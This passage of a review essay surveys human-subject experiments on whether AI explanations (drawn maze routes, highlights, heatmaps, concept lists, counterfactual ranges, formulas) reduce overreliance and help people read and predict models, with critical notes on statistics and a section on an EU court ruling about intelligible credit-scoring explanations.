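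The third experiment made mistakes easier to see. For 16 people the line stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15 it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people do not overrely on an AI when they know it is wrong. But few real systems could offer this kind of help. To turn the line blue, a system must detect that its route has crossed a wall, and it could then reject the route instead of recommending it.

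In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved large mazes, and raising the reward for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. The drawn route reduced it too, as it had in an earlier experiment. Because this result was repeated with new participants, the drawn route's benefit in large mazes is the most secure finding of the series.

The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Its 76 participants could work with the AI's prediction alone for 100 credits, or also get an explanation and earn fewer. The researchers adjusted the lower reward until people had no preference between the two options. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. Those 19 credits were worth about two cents, out of a full reward of ten cents.

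Mazes suit the theory unusually well because each has one right answer and every wrong explanation is easy to recognize. Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues began two experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text, much like the sentence about Ulm. They stopped both early because the effect did not appear to be large. They suspect the questions were too easy, since many participants reported skimming the passage or searching it for key words. A highlight saves little effort if the answer is easy to find without it. This interpretation fits their theory, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. It also implies that explanations help most when a task takes a lot of work to solve but very little to check, and such tasks may be uncommon outside puzzles.

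### Laborious tasks and unclear ones

The next experiment appears to show the opposite pattern. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that explanations reduced overreliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

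The two experiments differ in what makes a task hard. A large maze takes more work than a small one, but it has a clear solution that anyone can reach with enough patience. The biographies all took roughly the same effort to read, and the hard ones were those that fitted more than one profession. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues had participants classify biographies without AI support and recorded how far they agreed. If *m* is the share who chose the most popular of the five answers, then

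difficulty = 1 − (*m* − 0.2)/0.8.

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly, as they would be if people guessed. If 60% choose the same profession, the score is 0.5. The score measures disagreement, so a biography that misleads everyone in the same way counts as easy.

People accepted more of the AI's wrong answers as the biographies got harder, and the increase was steeper for those who saw highlights. Compared with people who saw no highlights, they accepted fewer wrong answers on the easiest biographies and slightly more on the hardest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can use highlights to check an answer only if they more or less know the right answer already. If so, such explanations would help someone supervising a machine that makes many simple decisions, but not someone who needs help with a difficult one.

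The finding is fragile. The effect of highlights depended significantly on difficulty for how often people accepted wrong answers (p = 0.039), but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared each group with unaided decisions, they found no significant difference between people with and without highlights at any level. The AI was wrong on only 14 biographies, many of them moderately difficult, and the analysis does not account for differences between individual biographies, so a few unusual ones could have produced the pattern.

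If the result holds, it fits another part of the theory better than the cost-benefit account, which predicts no effect on easy biographies because highlights save no effort there. Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect either. But someone who can see that a biography describes a surgeon is in a good position to notice that the AI has relied on an irrelevant word. Like the mark outside the lung, the highlight can reveal a mistake without showing that any answer is correct. This helps only readers who already have a good idea of what the answer should be, whereas a line through a maze also helps people who have no idea where the exit is.

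### Is "checkable" a label given after the fact?

The broadest evidence for the theory is Fok and Weld's table of 29 results from earlier experiments. For each result, they record whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether the team achieved complementary performance, meaning that it beat both of its members. In 21 cases, they judge that the explanation did not allow verification, and the team did not achieve complementary performance. In another five, they judge that the explanation did allow verification, and the team beat both members. These five include the maze experiments and several in which people answered factual or reading questions using written rationales.

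The remaining three had explanations that did not allow verification, but the teams still succeeded. Fok and Weld do not count these as exceptions, because people who saw only the AI's predictions and confidence also achieved complementary performance. Two of the three come from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also notes that the teams in those experiments succeeded in every condition.

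On this reading, the theory fits all 29 results. The chance of matching exactly the five successes by labeling five results checkable at random is one in 118,755. But Fok and Weld could see the outcomes when they assigned the labels, and they describe no procedure for doing so. Some of their choices are debatable. They label written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts uncheckable in an experiment by Parrish and colleagues, which failed, but checkable in one by Bowman and colleagues, which succeeded. The rationales in the second experiment were interactive, which may justify the different labels, but the table would be more convincing if someone unaware of the results had assigned them.

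In their table, Fok and Weld treat it as unclear whether explanations helped in the third unexplained success, an image-classification experiment by Taesiri and colleagues. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they cite the same experiment as evidence that explanations can reveal a model's errors and so produce complementary performance.

Explanations in newer studies are just as hard to label as checkable or uncheckable. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists with explainable AI identified lung lesions more precisely than radiologists whose AI gave no explanation. An explanation that marks a spot on a scan could count as checkable, because a radiologist can look there and recognise a lesion, but it could equally count as a feature attribution, which Fok and Weld usually regard as uncheckable. Because their theory allows both labels, this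 result cannot count against it.

The claim that checkable explanations improve decisions also risks being circular. If "checkable" means that an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, better decisions follow almost by definition. Fok and Weld concede that their theory may seem self-evident. It is informative only if researchers establish how easy an explanation is to check before they see whether it improves decisions. The maze experiments come closest to this, since Vasconcelos and colleagues chose the formats in advance and publicly registered most of their predictions. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the table, even though they cover only one artificial task.

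Deceptive texts pose a more direct challenge. Fok and Weld classify highlights on suspicious reviews as uncheckable, and no single phrase can prove that a review is fake. Yet the re-analysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End* found that explanations did help people with such texts. Both findings can be true, because an explanation may improve on the prediction alone without making the person and AI together outperform the AI. But they suggest a rival theory, in which explanations help when they supply relevant information that people lack, even if it cannot settle any particular case. In the formula's terms, such information only has to raise *d* without raising *f* too much. The challenge is weaker if much of the gain came from greater trust in a very accurate AI.

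The theory gives no clear prediction for the logic questions, where ChatGPT-5's explanations helped so much. The table classes the written rationales that Bansal and colleagues used for such questions as uncheckable, which suggests there would be no gain. The example of the three exits suggests there would be one, because ChatGPT-5 described every answer option, much as an AI might draw the route to every exit. Fok and Weld had proposed in 2023 that this would help, but they did not have logic questions in mind, and nobody had established beforehand that ChatGPT-5's explanations were easy to check. The gain is therefore encouraging for the theory but was not a test of it.

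The effort of checking may also help explain why written rationales helped so much less with the visual puzzles. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* suggests that readers had to translate words into shapes and positions, whereas the logic questions and their explanations were both in words. The written directions through a maze required a similar translation and were equally useless. However, students rated their understanding of the visual puzzle rationales at 4.1 out of 5, so either the translation did not feel difficult or such ratings are a poor measure of its difficulty. The two experiments also used different AI models, so the format may not explain the difference at all.

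Even when an explanation makes checking easier, people may finish sooner instead of catching more mistakes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers were true. Seeing relevant passages or a language model's explanations made them faster without making them less accurate overall. But when the answers were lists or summaries, people were slightly less accurate with either aid than with the full document, and those who saw the model's explanations accepted more of its answers. The paper suggests that they may have been avoiding effort. Fok and Weld count faster decisions as a benefit, so the overall result supports them, but it would not reassure anyone who wants explanations to expose errors.

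### Do people read the explanations at all?

A simpler account of the disappointing results is that people pay little attention to explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 online participants who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made each prediction alone, then again after seeing the AI's suggestion. Most also saw which facts about the student had influenced the AI, shown as highlights, a bar chart or a written description. In the later part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and its explanation.

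If hardly anyone reads an explanation, it makes little difference whether it can be checked. But the hidden instruction probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already decided and they had little reason to read on. In general, people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them as when it did not.

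People also did not decide better when they took longer. They were right 75.1% of the time when they spent less than two seconds on the final decision, and 66.8% when they spent more than 20. They probably spent longer on the harder cases, so this does not mean that reading was harmful, but there is no sign that more reading would have helped.

The written descriptions held people's attention about four times as long as the AI's suggestion alone, and they made people much more likely to adopt its answer. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read the descriptions switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and in 73.3% of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right. This is close to the case where *d* equals *f*, in which an explanation changes how much people trust the AI but not how well they judge it. The figures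 come from a small subgroup in an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that holding people's attention is not enough if the explanation gives them nothing to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which forcing people to think harder made them accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones.

People may be inattentive because the explanations are not worth reading. In the large mazes, people with a drawn route accepted fewer wrong answers than people with written directions, although both groups had the same pay and information. A reluctance to read laborious explanations could produce this difference, as the cost-benefit account predicts, but a general reluctance to read explanations could not. It is less clear that people would notice a checkable explanation in everyday use. A quotation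 under an answer is much easier to skip than a line drawn across a maze, particularly when the reader expected that answer.

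## Which kinds of explanation can lay people read correctly?

Reading an explanation correctly means understanding the information it contains without drawing conclusions it does not support. In experiments, lay people read plots, ranges of values and example pictures fairly well, but struggled with equations and highlighted concepts. Many people also inferred things that the explanation did not establish.

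Jin and colleagues identified twelve forms of explanation that they judged to need no technical knowledge, including feature scores, similar examples and decision rules. They then discussed these forms with 32 lay people. The discussions show what people like and dislike about each form, but not how accurately they read it. The experiments below measured accuracy. Those on images date from 2021 and 2022, and the later ones mostly concern loans, health risks and house prices.

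### Scores that add up

A feature attribution starts out as a list of numbers. Each part of the input gets a score, which is positive if that part pushed the model towards a given answer and negative if it pushed the model away. In the simplest case,

total = starting value + sum of the scores,

and the model gives that answer if the total is above zero. Suppose a new classifier treats the film review from earlier in this way. Its starting value, before it takes any words into account, is 0.3. "Gorgeous" adds 1.3, "charming" 1.0 and "lovely" 0.8. "Dull" subtracts 1.6, "checking my watch" 0.9 and "Save your money" 0.4. The total is

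0.3 + 1.3 + 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.6 − 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5,

so the classifier answers "positive", but only just. Many classifiers turn a total *t* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), which gives 62% here. Without the word "lovely", the total would be −0.3 and the answer would be "negative".

Highlighting the three favourable words leaves out the size of each score, the negative scores and the starting value, so a reader can't work out the prediction from the highlights. A short review with the same three words and no complaints would have a total of 3.4 and a probability of 97%, but its highlights would look the same.

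Even the full list can mislead. If a classifier only adds up word scores, deleting a word changes the total by exactly that word's score. But a neural network may respond to "lovely" differently depending on the words around it. An attribution method can still divide the network's output for this review into word scores that add up correctly, but deleting a word will not necessarily change the output by that word's score.

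### Heatmaps and similar photographs

A heatmap is a feature attribution for an image. One common method, GradCAM, works backwards through a neural network to find the regions that most strengthened the predicted label. Another, Extremal Perturbation, searches for a small set of pixels that makes the network as confident as possible in that label. Both methods show which region mattered, but not what about it mattered. If a heatmap covers a bird's chest, the network may have responded to its colour, its shape or the texture of its feathers.

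Example-based explanations show the reader the training photographs that the network treats as most similar to the new one. The reader then compares them with the new photograph and decides whether they show the same thing.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heatmaps with example photographs in a study of 320 lay participants. Each person saw photographs with a network's label and its confidence, and judged whether each label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar photographs with the same label. About half the participants saw photographs from a thousand categories of animals and objects, and the rest saw photographs from 120 breeds of dog. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

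| Shown with the label and confidence | Varied categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On the varied categories, people who saw similar photographs did significantly better than people who saw GradCAM heatmaps. For example, when the network mistook a bird called a bee-eater for a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Adding GradCAM to the confidence score barely helped. People did no better with GradCAM than with a heatmap of the most prominent object, which a separate program produced without any information about the network's decision. This suggests that people learned little from GradCAM beyond where the main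 object was.

No explanation improved on the confidence score for dog breeds. People did significantly worse with similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation, while the other two heatmaps made no detectable difference. The similar photographs often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the dog being classified. Someone who cannot tell a Bernese mountain dog from a Gordon setter will probably take three pictures of the wrong breed as confirmation that the prediction is correct.

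However, the study used an unusual mix of photographs. The network mislabeled two thirds of them, and the researchers had subtly altered half of those to fool it. Anyone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs in their natural proportions. By these estimates, people shown similar photographs did best on dogs, at 82.9%. On the varied categories, people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%, against 84.8% for those with the confidence score alone. The study therefore does not support a fixed ranking of heatmaps and similar photographs, and its accuracy estimates for ordinary photographs are higher for both than the figures in the table.

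The experiment also casts doubt on the common shortcut of grading heatmaps by automatically checking whether they cover the object in the picture. These grades had almost no relation to how well people judged the labels, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.22.

*Comparables XAI* (2026) does part of the comparison for the reader by presenting each example with a trace of the adjustments that lead from it to the case at hand. Users gained a more accurate understanding. They also treated distant examples as less reliable, which is reassuring because an example that needs many adjustments is weaker evidence about the case.

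### Concepts

Concept-based explanations replace pixels and single words with broader ideas. Researchers can produce one by running the model on a separate set of images whose contents people have labelled, then working out which contents go with which answers. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an explanation of the answer "bedroom" that uses 37 concepts. A bed adds 4.2 to the total, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, and so on down to a flower, which subtracts 0.1. The arithmetic is the same as for the film review, but the reader must first decide whether each of the 37 things is in the picture.

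Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well people can do this with 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a picture of a scene, and the website did the sums for four possible answers. A comparison group saw ten example images for each answer instead.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
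|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would have predicted the model's answer 25% of the time, so all four groups learned something. But people took longer with concepts than with examples, and the advantage of three to five points for concepts could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The researchers used only images for which a correct list of concepts leads to the model's answer. A website did the sums for the concept groups and the answer with the highest total became the prediction, so every error came from ticking the wrong concepts. People would presumably have done worse if they had to do the sums themselves.

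People can also find a concept explanation easy to read and still learn little about the model from it. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network using two image collections, they got very different results. For the answer "ice hockey arena", one collection produced concepts such as "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink", while the other produced "plaything" and "road". A lay reader who saw only one list could not know that the other existed.

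The results were much worse when the concepts had no names. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, and trained a network to tell them apart. The network relied mainly on the position of the legs, and less on the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks. The background and the animal's posture had no consistent influence. The researchers asked 240 people with academic degrees which of these five attributes were relevant to the network.

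One group saw only a grid of 50 images, sorted by how certain the network was of its answer. Another saw concepts that a program had discovered, each shown as a row of images with some regions highlighted. After the researchers excluded people who misunderstood the task or answered carelessly, 192 remained. The grid group was right 80.8% of the time and the concept group about 32%, although guessing would have scored 50%.

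A score so far below chance means the concepts misled people. About four in five of the concept group thought the background was relevant, and about two thirds thought the animal's colour was not. Many participants expected the program to highlight all of a relevant feature every time. One participant ruled out the legs because the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal.

Much of the poor result was due to the method. The discovered concepts were only weakly correlated with the network's answers, and highlighting a region cannot distinguish colour from shape when both belong to the same blocks. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against highlighting unnamed concepts, but weaker evidence about named ones such as "bed".

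### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation has the form "had X differed, the answer would have been Y". A program produces one by searching for an input that is close to the original but leads the model to a different answer. In its instructions to participants, *iFlip* (2026) gives the example of changing "The movie was boring" to "The movie was great", which turns the prediction from negative to positive. It also tells them that the change concerns the model's answer, which may not be correct. The reader doesn't have to calculate anything, because the explanation gives both the change and its result.

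For the invented animals, the counterfactuals were rows of images in which one animal gradually turned into the other. The 62 people who saw them were right 84.5% of the time, not significantly more than the 80.8% of those who saw the grid. They did better on the most important attributes. All of them recognised that the legs mattered (against 86% with the grid), and 82% recognised that colour did (against 59%). But the generated images also changed the background very slightly. Twenty-one people reported noticing this, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant, so the group did worse than the grid group on the background. Readers of a counterfactual reasonably assume that every change in it matters, but the software that produces it doesn't always ensure this.

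A counterfactual is also limited because it gives only one way to change a model's answer, when there are usually many. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that an income of $854 would have led to approval. The applicant cannot tell whether $800 or $1,200 would also have been enough. The lender could instead give a range, such as $412 to $1,013, that guarantees approval as long as the applicant's other details stay within their own ranges.

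In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues asked 252 lay people twelve questions about rejected loan applications, such as which change was most likely to get an application approved and whether a revised application would succeed. People whose explanations gave ranges of values answered 9.24 correctly on average, while people whose explanations gave single values answered 5.46. The lower score was probably not far above guessing, since most questions had only two to four possible answers.

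Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 described judging applications by how close they came to the values in the explanation. This method is unreliable because the threshold for approval may lie between the application's value and the one in the explanation. Ranges contain more information, and some of the questions were hard to answer without it, so the difference between the groups does not show that ranges are easier to read. That information is still important to an applicant who wants to know what to change. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show how much either version helped overall.

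*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation with no explanation. Its 236 participants estimated house prices after seeing an AI's estimate, either alone or with feature scores, a single-value counterfactual or ranges. Only the people given ranges came significantly closer to the true prices than those given no explanation. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although the paper describes ranges as clearly superior.

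Accurate price estimates are also weak evidence that participants understood the model. When participants later had to predict the AI's estimates for new houses, no group did significantly better than the others. Those who saw ranges were more willing to let the AI decide, and participants generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. The group that saw ranges may therefore have been more accurate because they followed a good model more closely, rather than because they understood it better. Many experiments that measure accuracy have the same ambiguity.

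### Reading too much into an explanation

People who understand an explanation may also draw conclusions that it does not support, which researchers call over-interpretation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. Its 200 British participants, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, read explanations of a model that predicted the risk of chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Only one of the two could be settled from the explanation.

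A bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model overall. People could use it to check whether glucose was the most important. The bars showed the size of each measurement's influence but not its direction, so people could not tell whether raising someone's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, though many assumed they could.

Participants correctly judged the statement they could check against the explanation 85% of the time with a plot of how two measurements affected the prediction, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a written counterfactual, and 50% with the model itself, shown as a decision tree or as an equation with a table of its numbers. Fewer recognised that the other statement went beyond the explanation. With the counterfactual, 39% did, and the study's regression results imply about 27% for the model itself, 24% for the plot and 20% for the bar chart.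 Choosing among the three answers at random would have given 33%.

The two explanations that people understood best were also the ones they over-interpreted most. With the bar chart, people who drew the unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who saw that it was unsupported. The explanations were accurate, so the errors came entirely from what people added to them.

Part of this pattern may come from the design of the quiz. "Cannot infer" was always the right answer to the open statement and never to the checkable one. Someone who finds an explanation confusing may choose "cannot infer" for both, and would then be scored as having noticed the explanation's limits. Participants rated the counterfactual and the model itself as harder to understand, so some of their apparent caution could have been confusion. Each explanation also had only one pair of statements, and some of the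 open statements may have been more tempting than others. The general finding is more secure than the ranking, because for every explanation, fewer than half the participants recognised its limits.

A counterfactual explanation shows that changing certain measurements would have been enough to change the prediction. Readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that those measurements carried the most weight in the original prediction. Other changes might also have worked.

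### Why no kind wins everywhere

Haag interprets such results with cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991. According to this theory, people solve a problem best when the form of the information matches the task. Otherwise they have to translate the information in their heads, which takes effort and causes mistakes. For instance, a timetable is good for finding out when the next train leaves, but a graph is better for seeing whether trains have become less punctual.

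The theory predicts that the best kind of explanation depends on the question. Ranges suit someone who wants to know what to change in a loan application. Similar photographs suit someone deciding whether a bird is a lorikeet, and a grid of sorted images suits someone asking what a network generally relies on. The theory could also explain why Haag's pooled results showed no reliable difference between types of explanation, since each type would do well in some tasks and badly in others.

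Compared with showing the confidence score, showing people similar photographs raised their accuracy by 3.6 points on varied categories but lowered it by 4.5 points on dog breeds. The question was the same in both cases, but people could see the relevant differences only in the varied categories. How well an explanation fits must therefore depend on what the reader knows as well as on the task.

The loan experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory, which implies that the format of an explanation should matter. VanNostrand and colleagues presented the same counterfactuals as tables of numbers, sentences or number lines, and found that format had no detectable effect on how many questions people answered correctly. Format did affect speed, as people took 6.0 minutes in total with number lines and 8.2 with sentences. It also affected confidence. Ranges made people surer of their answers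 than single values did in tables and sentences, but made no detectable difference on number lines. The content of the explanation made a far greater difference than its format.

It is also easy to credit cognitive fit after seeing the results. If ranges had failed, researchers could have said that ranges did not fit the task. To test the theory fairly, researchers would need to decide beforehand which kind of explanation suits which task, then give people both kinds for both tasks. Until someone does this, the theory is a reasonable guide to choosing an explanation, but it only weakly accounts for why one worked.

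### What European law counts as intelligible

The case of the Austrian customer who could not get a phone contract concerned what kind of explanation she was entitled to. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which assessed her credit, had told her that it gave certain data about her equal weight. The Vienna court handling the case said this information suggested that she was creditworthy, although the company's assessment had led to her refusal. An expert for the court thought the company should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

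In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a woman could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, even if the company's system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

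That suggestion is effectively a counterfactual explanation, though the Court permits it rather than requires it. The experiments partly support the Court's doubts about formulas, since only half of the participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues correctly judged a simple statement about a model they could see in full. But they did hardly better with a counterfactual, so replacing a formula with a counterfactual does not guarantee that people will understand the explanation. The Court's reference to "the extent" of a variation arguably fits ranges better than single values, and ranges also did better in the loan experiment.

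For the Court, though, the explanation is mainly meant to help people challenge the decision, not just get a different result next time. A counterfactual may not help with that. If it told the customer that a higher income would have got her the contract, she would know what to change but might have little to object to. She would have something to challenge if she learned that a different address would have been enough, though she still could not tell whether her address was the main reason for the refusal.

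## Can people predict what a model will do from its explanation?

Someone who has read an explanation of one answer may still be unable to predict the model's answers in other cases. In most experiments, explanations have improved people's predictions little or not at all. Explanations have often helped more when language models made the same kind of prediction.

### The simulation test

Researchers study this with a simulation test. A participant sees an input and the model's answer, perhaps with an explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to another input. The prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's answer, even when the model is wrong.

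Hase and Bansal tested their undergraduates' predictions in two ways. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to an edited version of that input, once without an explanation of the original answer and once with one.

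People could pass earlier simulation tests for the wrong reasons, and Hase and Bansal were the first to combine four controls against this. They never showed participants the explanation for an answer they were being asked to predict, because it could give the answer away (label leakage). They compared each person's predictions with ones the same person had made without explanations. They required a prediction for every input, because letting people skip inputs would make a method that explains only a few of them well look better than it is. They also used equal numbers of right and wrong model answers. A participant who ignored the model and always gave the true answer would correctly predict an 80% accurate model 80% of the time, but only half the time on this balanced set.

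One study tested five kinds of explanation on sentences from film reviews and on census records, from which a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Only two results were statistically significant. LIME, which scores how much each feature mattered, raised people's accuracy at predicting the model's output by 11 percentage points on the census records. Showing a similar known case raised it by nearly 10 points in the counterfactual tests, where people predicted the output for an altered input. However, the paper reports 20 comparisons, which group the same answers in two ways, so one significant result would be unsurprising even if no explanation worked. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points either way, so the study can't rule out useful effects for the other methods.

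One item that people found hard shows what the explanations lacked. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model's answer changed to negative. A method called Anchor had explained the original answer with the rule that a sentence containing "bittersweet" will probably be rated positive, but this rule did not cover sentences without that word. Another method, LIME, gave the replaced words tiny scores, which suggested that the answer would stay the same. People got only 7 of 13 predictions right. The edited sentence also barely makes sense, so the test itself may explain part of the difficulty. Hase and Bansal concede that no real review would read like their edited ones, but they wanted to cover everything a model might do.

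### Practice with a live model

People may need more practice with a model before they can predict what it will do. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave 173 online workers a lot of practice. Participants guessed whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the reviewer's opinion of the hotel. They could watch the confidence change as they typed, and most groups also saw highlights on the words that influenced the model. After every two reviews, they did a test review without highlights. In a session of about 90 minutes, the average participant saw the model's response to 225 different texts.

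The highlights did not help people guess the models' answers. One model was linear, meaning that it added up a weight for each word, like the earlier film-review classifier. People who had seen the weights as highlights guessed its answers correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had not. With BERT, a more complex language model, people were right 57.1% of the time without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% of the time with one of four kinds of explanation. None of these differences was statistically significant, and all the scores are close to random guessing.

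The highlights on the linear model were accurate, so unfaithful highlights cannot explain the failure. A more likely reason is that a hotel review contains dozens of words, and to predict the model's answer people would have to remember a weight for each word and add the weights up. Lowering the model's confidence is easier because people only need to know a few words that push the answer one way.

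Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, then gave one group of people its lists of the 20 words most typical of each answer. On the test reviews, where the lists were no longer visible, this group changed BERT's answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for people who had never seen explanations. But the same group guessed BERT's answers correctly only 55.7% of the time. People can evidently learn enough about a model to manipulate it without being able to predict what it will do.

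### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

People can predict a model more easily when all of it fits on the screen and is quick to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used only floor area and number of bathrooms, and the other used eight features. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its estimates. The researchers built the two versions to give the same estimates for almost all the flats in the experiments, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from the presentation.

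In the first experiment, participants predicted the model's estimate for each flat before seeing it. Showing them the model's formula helped only when the formula was short. According to the version of the paper published in 2021, predictions for the two-feature model were off by $132,000 on average when people could see the formula and $206,000 when they couldn't. For the eight-feature model, the average error was $261,000 with the formula visible and $239,000 with it hidden.

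Both formulas added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat had. To exploit this weakness, the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet (67 square metres), which the model clearly overpriced. With the two-feature model, people who saw the formula valued the flat at $1.48 million on average, and people who didn't valued it at $1.36 million. With the eight-feature model, the averages were $1.38 million and $1.25 million. In both cases, people who saw the formula gave valuations closer to the model's inflated price. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

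People who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed that the model would account for the flat's strange layout. It didn't, so they predicted its estimate badly, even though they were right about the flat itself. Predicting a model's answers is a different skill from catching its errors, because people have to apply the model's rule even where it is foolish to predict an answer, but have to judge the case for themselves and notice that the model's answer differs from theirs to catch an error. Someone who knows the rule could do both, but in these experiments the formula seems to have drawn people's attention away from the flat.

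The other two experiments support this interpretation. In the third, participants priced all the flats before they saw the model, and the visible formula did no detectable harm. In the fourth, participants saw the model from the start and the harm returned, but it disappeared for those who also saw a message saying the flat was unusual. Anchoring may explain some of the original effect, since participants had just written down their prediction of the model's estimate and could still see it. But it cannot explain all of it, because the harm also appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out that step.

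People who saw the short formula followed the model's estimates for ordinary flats no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, even though copying the estimates would have made them more accurate.

### Language models as readers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used language models instead of human participants, which allowed a far larger test. They put yes-or-no questions to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Most questions described a person from a real dataset and asked, for example, whether the patient had heart disease or whether the employee would soon resign. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five language models then acted as readers and predicted its answer about another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two respects.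 Each reader predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The test used 7,000 such pairs of questions. Because the second case also came from real data, none of the pairs contained nonsense such as a film "vibrant with devoid events".

The difference between the readers' accuracy with and without explanations is the simulatability gain. Its drawback is that readers who already predict well have little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible, and call the result the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

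NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose readers predict 70% of a model's answers without explanations and 79% with them. The gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 9/30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the readers' errors. An improvement from 90% to 93% would also give an NSG of 0.30, although it is only a third as large in percentage points. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative value means they made prediction worse. The measure becomes unstable when readers are nearly perfect without explanations, since a change from 98% to 99% gives an NSG of 0.50.

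Explanations helped readers predict all 18 models. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A perfect score was impossible because a language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. For Qwen3-32B, a reader who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have had an NSG of 77.8%. With the explanations, the NSG was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

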